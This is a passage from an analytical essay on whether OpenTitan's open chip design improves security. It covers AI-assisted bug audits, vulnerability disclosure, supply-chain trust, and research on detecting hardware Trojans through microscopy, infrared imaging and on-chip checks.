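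Human confirmation has limits too. When more than one Caliptra maintainer judged the same findings, they agreed only 51% of the time, mainly because one gave more weight to whether a bug was exploitable by itself. For OpenTitan, the researchers report only the final verdicts.

Four of the five authors did the work while at Google, and two of them, Miguel Osorio and Timothy Trippel, had also worked on SYNFI. But the new tool's code is on GitHub, so outsiders could run it on OpenTitan with a different model and a wider scope.

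### Do many eyes find the bugs?

When Google (2019) announced OpenTitan, it argued that with an open design "issues can be discovered early". This is the "many eyes" argument from open-source software, that the more people can read code, the more bugs they will find. According to the project's home page, OpenTitan and Ibex have more than 300 contributors and 8,400 GitHub issues between them. Those numbers are signs of an active project, but they don't measure how many people are looking for security flaws.

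The documented findings suggest that expertise and tools matter more than the number of readers. They came from specialists who had a particular method and, in most cases, help from the project. The eight bugs in the AI audit were in public code, but nobody had reported them until researchers spent less than $200 on scans.

Public code made the random-number finding possible, because it let the researchers choose OpenTitan as a test case for their own paper. The maker of a closed chip can hire a laboratory, invite academics under a confidentiality agreement or run AI agents on its own code, but it is much less likely to hear from a university group it never contacted.

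Nasahl and colleagues acknowledge that with an open design "an attacker also could discover potential attack vectors", and AI agents reduce the cost for attackers too. The usual reply is Kerckhoffs' principle, which tells designers to assume that attackers know everything except the key, as they may well do once they have taken a chip apart. Secrecy has not reliably protected closed designs. The unfixable flaws that MacDonald and colleagues cite include ones in Apple devices and the Nintendo Switch, where the boot ROM code was not public.

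The OpenTitan project says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that lowRISC's security team investigates and patches reported vulnerabilities before making them public. That order works well for ROM_EXT, which can be updated. It is less reassuring for flaws in the ROM or the RTL, which stay in every chip already sold, because publication also tells attackers about a weakness that owners may be unable to fix.

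Caliptra's maintainers disclosed a case of this kind in August 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a flaw in Caliptra's ROM and firmware that could let someone with access to a company's signing service unlock debugging on the wrong device. Chips already made with an affected ROM will keep the faulty code. The flaw's severity score is only 1.8 out of 10, so publishing it probably did little harm.

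Deciding when to disclose a serious flaw would be much harder. Publishing it would let owners replace or isolate their devices, but would also help attackers who had not yet found it. Keeping quiet would work only until someone else discovered it, which could be soon with an open design, because another researcher could run the same AI tool or notice the repair in the public code. Kerckhoffs' principle is a good rule for designing a chip, but it doesn't settle when to disclose a flaw already in people's devices.

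### Does independent review support the case?

The project has a good record of acting on what reviewers find. It strengthened the AES engine, accepted the patch to the memory controller and replaced the random-number generator. It is too early to tell whether it will act on the eight bugs from the AI audit.

The evidence that the reviewers were independent is weaker. Google or lowRISC employees took part in most of the published work, and the laboratory is now a partner. Insiders can be excellent reviewers because they know where the design is fragile, and their willingness to publish flaws in their own project counts in its favour. But they may share the designers' assumptions, and outsiders can't easily tell what they chose not to examine.

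The third premise therefore supports the modest conclusion but not the strong one. Even so, a closed chip with an AVA_VAN.5 certificate would have a form of outside assurance that OpenTitan apparently still lacks. It would be most useful for a laboratory with no ties to the project to test production chips and publish its measurements, including the attacks that succeeded.

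## Whether a manufactured chip matches the published design

The fourth premise is that the chip in the device still matches the published design. Users can often compile an open-source program and check that the result is identical to the official download, but no such check exists for a chip. Several companies turn the public RTL into gates, the gates into a layout and the layout into silicon, and they add closed parts along the way.

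### From RTL to laptop

| Step | Who acts | What the public can see | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the RTL | OpenTitan contributors | Code, tests and results | Simulation and proof |
| Synthesis into gates | Chipmaker | Apparently not the production netlist | Logic equivalence checking |
| Adding memories and analogue parts | Chipmaker and suppliers | Interfaces and simplified models | Suppliers' tests and sample chips |
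| Layout | Chipmaker | Apparently nothing | Comparison of the layout with the netlist |
| Masks and wafers | Foundry | Nothing | Electrical tests; microscope images of samples |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging company | Some of the procedure | Electrical tests |
| Loading of keys | Silicon Creator | The specification | Certificate signed by the Creator |
| Shipping | Carriers and device makers | Tracking and seals | Seals and attestation |

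In synthesis, a design tool builds the netlist from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as inverters and AND gates. Logic equivalence checking then shows whether the tool preserved the design. It pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist and proves that the logic feeding both registers gives the same value for every input. Outsiders would need the netlist to repeat this proof.

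Engineers next decide where each cell and wire goes. The resulting layout file gives the exact shapes on every layer of the chip. A second program extracts a circuit from those shapes and compares it with the netlist. The foundry then uses the file to make masks, the stencils that print the shapes onto silicon. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that one person with access to the files could alter them at this stage. The chipmaker's earlier checks would not catch the change, because they ran on the original file. When Google announced the Chromebooks, it named Nuvoton as the chip's producer but did not identify the foundry or the process size.

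Shipping adds a smaller risk. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang writes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on his blog bunniestudios, that anyone can buy most kinds of tamper-evident tape by the roll. Someone could open a parcel overnight, and few customers would return it for arriving a day late.

### The closed parts of Earl Grey

Earl Grey's clocks, voltage regulators, random-number source and attack sensors sit in a block that OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* calls the chip's "analog and security companion". Some code for this block is public, but the analogue circuit is not. A comment in OpenTitan's *top earlgrey asic*, the source file for the whole chip, refers to an "internal oscillator model". When meisnere (2026) submitted new code for the block, a reviewer noticed that old typos had returned, possibly because a closed-source generator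 produced the files.

OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* divides the one-time-programmable memory (OTP) into a public controller and a proprietary memory, which must translate between OpenTitan's standard interface and its own. According to an older copy of OpenTitan, a generic model replaces the proprietary part in simulation and on FPGAs. OpenTitan's *prim_generic* folder has similar models for flash, RAM, ROM, pads and clock cells. Outsiders can use these models to test the surrounding logic, but not to check what the chipmaker installed in their place.

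A rigged random-number source would probably be the most dangerous of the closed parts. OpenTitan surrounds the source with open digital logic, including health checks that can detect when it gets stuck or strongly favours one value. But a rigged source could pass these checks and still produce numbers that its designer can predict, which would let the designer guess keys generated on the chip. The closed memories pose less risk because the open controllers can scramble data before storing it, so a spy circuit inside the flash might see only scrambled data.

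### The manufacturer in the threat model

OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model* includes attackers with physical access during manufacturing and insiders who compromise key loading. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* treats both the foundry and the packaging and test company as "untrusted to maintain the secrecy" of certain assets. A new chip therefore starts in a raw state, where it can only move to a test state, and only when it receives a secret token. This first token is the same for every device, so a leak would expose all chips still in the raw state. OpenTitan also defines locked test states that let the Creator protect chips between manufacturing steps.

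These measures stop a manufacturer from learning secrets or misusing unfinished chips. The threat model does not list altered layouts or hardware Trojans, so OpenTitan in effect trusts the foundry to build the right circuit, though not to keep a secret. The physical attacks it does list are side-channel analysis and fault injection, which are also the main subject of OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines*.

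### What attestation and ownership transfer can show

Attestation lets a chip prove to another computer which keys and firmware it holds. During manufacture, the chip generates a key called the Creator Identity, and the Silicon Creator signs a certificate for it. According to OpenTitan, the chip uses this key to sign certificates about the device, its ROM and ROM_EXT configuration, and a second key called the Owner Identity. The chip then uses the Owner Identity to attest to the first stage of the owner's firmware. A server that trusts the Creator can check the signatures in order and compare the reported firmware with what it expects.

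Attestation works well against a counterfeit swapped in during shipping, which would have no certified key. It does not work against a Trojan added at the foundry. The altered chip would go through the usual process, receive a genuine certificate and report the correct firmware, because the chip can measure its code but not its gates. In *Security*, the OpenTitan project requires Creators to "endorse the authenticity of the hardware", on condition that it follows the project's implementation guidelines. But that endorsement rests on the Creator's word, and the Creator may not know what the foundry did.

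Ownership transfer has the same limit. A new owner can install new keys and firmware, but they will run on the same gates. Ownership transfer also does little for most laptop buyers. OpenTitan describes up to three parties that deal with a chip, and leaves the end user out of its security model. Google presumably remains the Silicon Owner of a Chromebook's chip after the laptop is sold.

### How well inspectors can find a hardware Trojan

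A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture, and no update can remove it. It might leak a key, switch the chip off or disable a security check, and it can stay inactive until a rare signal triggers it.

The most direct way to find a Trojan is to compare the chip with its layout file. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) did this for four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Thorben Moos, a team member, had designed the chips earlier and still had the files. Since nobody could plant Trojans in finished chips, he made ten small changes to each layout file so that it no longer matched the chip. Without knowing where the changes were, his colleagues then milled and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the file.

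| Process size | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found every added cell and missed only three changes, in which the red team had replaced one cell with another. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. The researchers suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning might find the missed changes.

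Dorschel and colleagues, including Moos, reexamined the same images and found that better equipment would solve only part of the problem. They compared cells by the pattern of their vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The 28 nm library had five pairs of cells with identical patterns but different functions, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one pair each. The 65 nm library had near matches. Most of the look-alikes were opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input through unchanged.

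The team altered layouts of Ibex to show what an attacker could do with such cells. Swapping three cells at 65 nm, or two at 28 nm, made the processor treat all code as fully privileged. A program could then read protected keys or bypass secure boot. lowRISC's proof about the Ibex RTL would still be valid, because the swaps did not change the RTL.

The team did not manufacture these chips or check whether electrical tests would expose them. Ordinary factory tests might well do so, because a gate that always outputs the opposite value is an easy fault to notice. In Earl Grey, an attacker would probably also have to alter both lockstep copies of Ibex. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would be harder to catch in testing, but it would need more cells, which would make it easier to find with a microscope.

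Designers can avoid the look-alike problem by telling the synthesis tool not to use the nine cell types in the 28 nm pairs, so that any swap has to replace a cell with one that looks different. This enlarged the test design by only 0.013%. With their new comparison method, the researchers also found all 40 of the original changes, though with more false alarms at 65 nm. Earl Grey went into production about a year before this advice appeared. The study covers only an attacker who swaps cells from the standard library. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that "no practical defenses are feasible" if a foundry can change anything, including the chemical doping of individual transistors.

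Designers can also try to make Trojans hard to insert. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 designers hardened 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the best-optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Checks built into the chip

OpenTitan's public tests contain assertions, short rules about how signals should behave. In *Reusing Verification Assertions as Security Checkers for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Eslami, Ghasempouri and Pagliarini (2022) asked whether a chipmaker could build these rules into the chip as circuits that raise an alarm when a Trojan violates a rule. They took 108 assertions from the register modules of 35 OpenTitan blocks and calculated the share of points in each circuit where a change could affect an assertion's output.

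For most blocks the share was below 1%, and the highest was 4.77%. These assertions check small details of an interface, so most of a circuit can misbehave without violating them. Assertions for the alert handler, which responds to signs of attack, covered more because they describe what the whole block should do. Each one reduced speed, or increased power or area, by at most about 3%.

The foundry could disable even detectors with perfect coverage, because it builds them too. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) raises this objection to any detector built into the chip. It also states that external measurements of power and timing usually miss Trojans smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. In a chip with a million cells, that threshold is 100 to 1,000 cells, far more than the two or three swapped in Ibex.

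### Infrared inspection and Baochip-1x

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so buyers cannot use it to check a chip they intend to use. Huang (2023) introduced a nondestructive method called IRIS. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip that is already on its circuit board. Huang has since built a machine that scans a whole chip in minutes.

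On a 130 nm chip, IRIS has a reasonable chance of counting all the gates. On a 22 nm chip, a gate may be only a few pixels wide, but the image can still rule out more than a couple of dozen hidden extra registers. IRIS cannot show most of the wiring or reveal a change in doping, and at 22 nm it would probably miss a swapped cell.

Huang therefore combines it with scan chains, which link a chip's registers so that a tester can load a pattern, run the logic for a step and read the result. On its own, this test is easy to defeat, because a Trojan can detect it and behave normally until it ends. But the Trojan needs extra gates to do that, and the infrared image limits how many it can have. The combination works only if the manufacturer leaves the back of the chip visible and releases the test patterns. Chipmakers usually keep the patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before sale.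 OpenTitan chips also permanently leave their test states before they go into use.

Huang's own chip, Baochip-1x, which TSMC makes on a 22 nm process, is designed for this kind of inspection. He explains in bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* that the RTL is public for everything that computes on data, while the bus framework, the USB circuit and analogue parts such as voltage regulators are closed. He compares the closed parts to wires, since whatever goes in should come out unchanged, but concedes that this does not rule out a back door.

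In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, Huang reports that the memory blocks visible in infrared match those in the public RTL. Without this check, a malicious designer could hide several kilobytes of memory that software would never find. He estimates that, after the inspection, at most a few dozen bytes could remain hidden, and only if the attacker could customise the memory at the foundry.

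But a chip that is easier to inspect isn't necessarily better designed. A reader of Huang's blog looked at the public code for Baochip-1x's AES engine and argued that its masking method had long been known to leak, and that OpenTitan's was much stronger. Huang replied that he had not reviewed that block and found the criticism believable. CrossBar, the company that designed most of the chip, has since published a defence of its choices.

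### Is the RTL enough of a reference?

OpenTitan's best defense is that inspectors of an open chip at least know what should be there. Baochip-1x shows that this helps with coarse checks, such as counting memory blocks. A cell-by-cell comparison needs the layout file, which outsiders cannot recreate from the RTL because different tools and settings would produce different gates in different places. In principle, they could photograph every layer, work out the circuit and compare it with the RTL, but that would take far more work than what Puschner and colleagues did.

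Foundries' confidentiality rules make it hard to publish the layout. In another post on bunniestudios, Huang describes a company called Cramium that wanted to make its security chip as open as its foundry agreements allowed, but not down to the transistors. A laboratory working under the same agreements could prove that the netlist matches the public RTL, check the layout against the netlist, compare sample chips with the layout and publish its verdict. Fraunhofer AISEC worked on opened production chips, but its published account describes attacks on them and no such comparison.

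### Choosing another manufacturer

Google argues that because the design is free to use, a buyer can have several suppliers or control manufacturing from end to end. This is an advantage over a closed chip, whose buyer must accept the maker's choice of foundry. But adding a manufacturer is expensive, because it would need its own memories, analogue circuits, layout and masks, and would have to test them all. Huang could afford Baochip-1x only because CrossBar let him put his processor in unused space on its own chip. Nuvoton is the only company known to be producing Earl Grey.

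### How the answer depends on the buyer

A laptop owner can do almost nothing to check whether the chip matches the published design. They have no layout file or test access, and they can't choose the foundry. They rely on the chance that somebody else will inspect the chip, and on the damage to a manufacturer's business if it were caught selling chips that don't match.

A company the size of Google is in a much stronger position because it could obtain the layout in confidence and have a laboratory image a few chips from each delivery. If someone had altered the masks, every chip would carry the Trojan and one sample could reveal it. Sampling is much weaker against a targeted attack that alters only some chips. If 1% of the chips were altered, a random sample of ten would include an altered chip less than 10% of the time.

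Inspection is not enough for a state that distrusts the foundry's government, because the foundry might make changes that no affordable microscope would show. The state would do better to have the chip made somewhere it trusts. An open design helps most in this case, because the state could start from tested RTL instead of designing its own root of trust, though it would still need trusted suppliers for the closed parts.

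The fourth premise is the weakest. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with Earl Grey, and in all these studies the researchers planted the changes themselves. But no public evidence shows that the chips match the RTL, and the closed parts have no published design to match, so the strong conclusion fails. The modest conclusion still holds because it is only a comparison with closed chips, whose buyers also have to trust a foundry and usually have less to check its work against.
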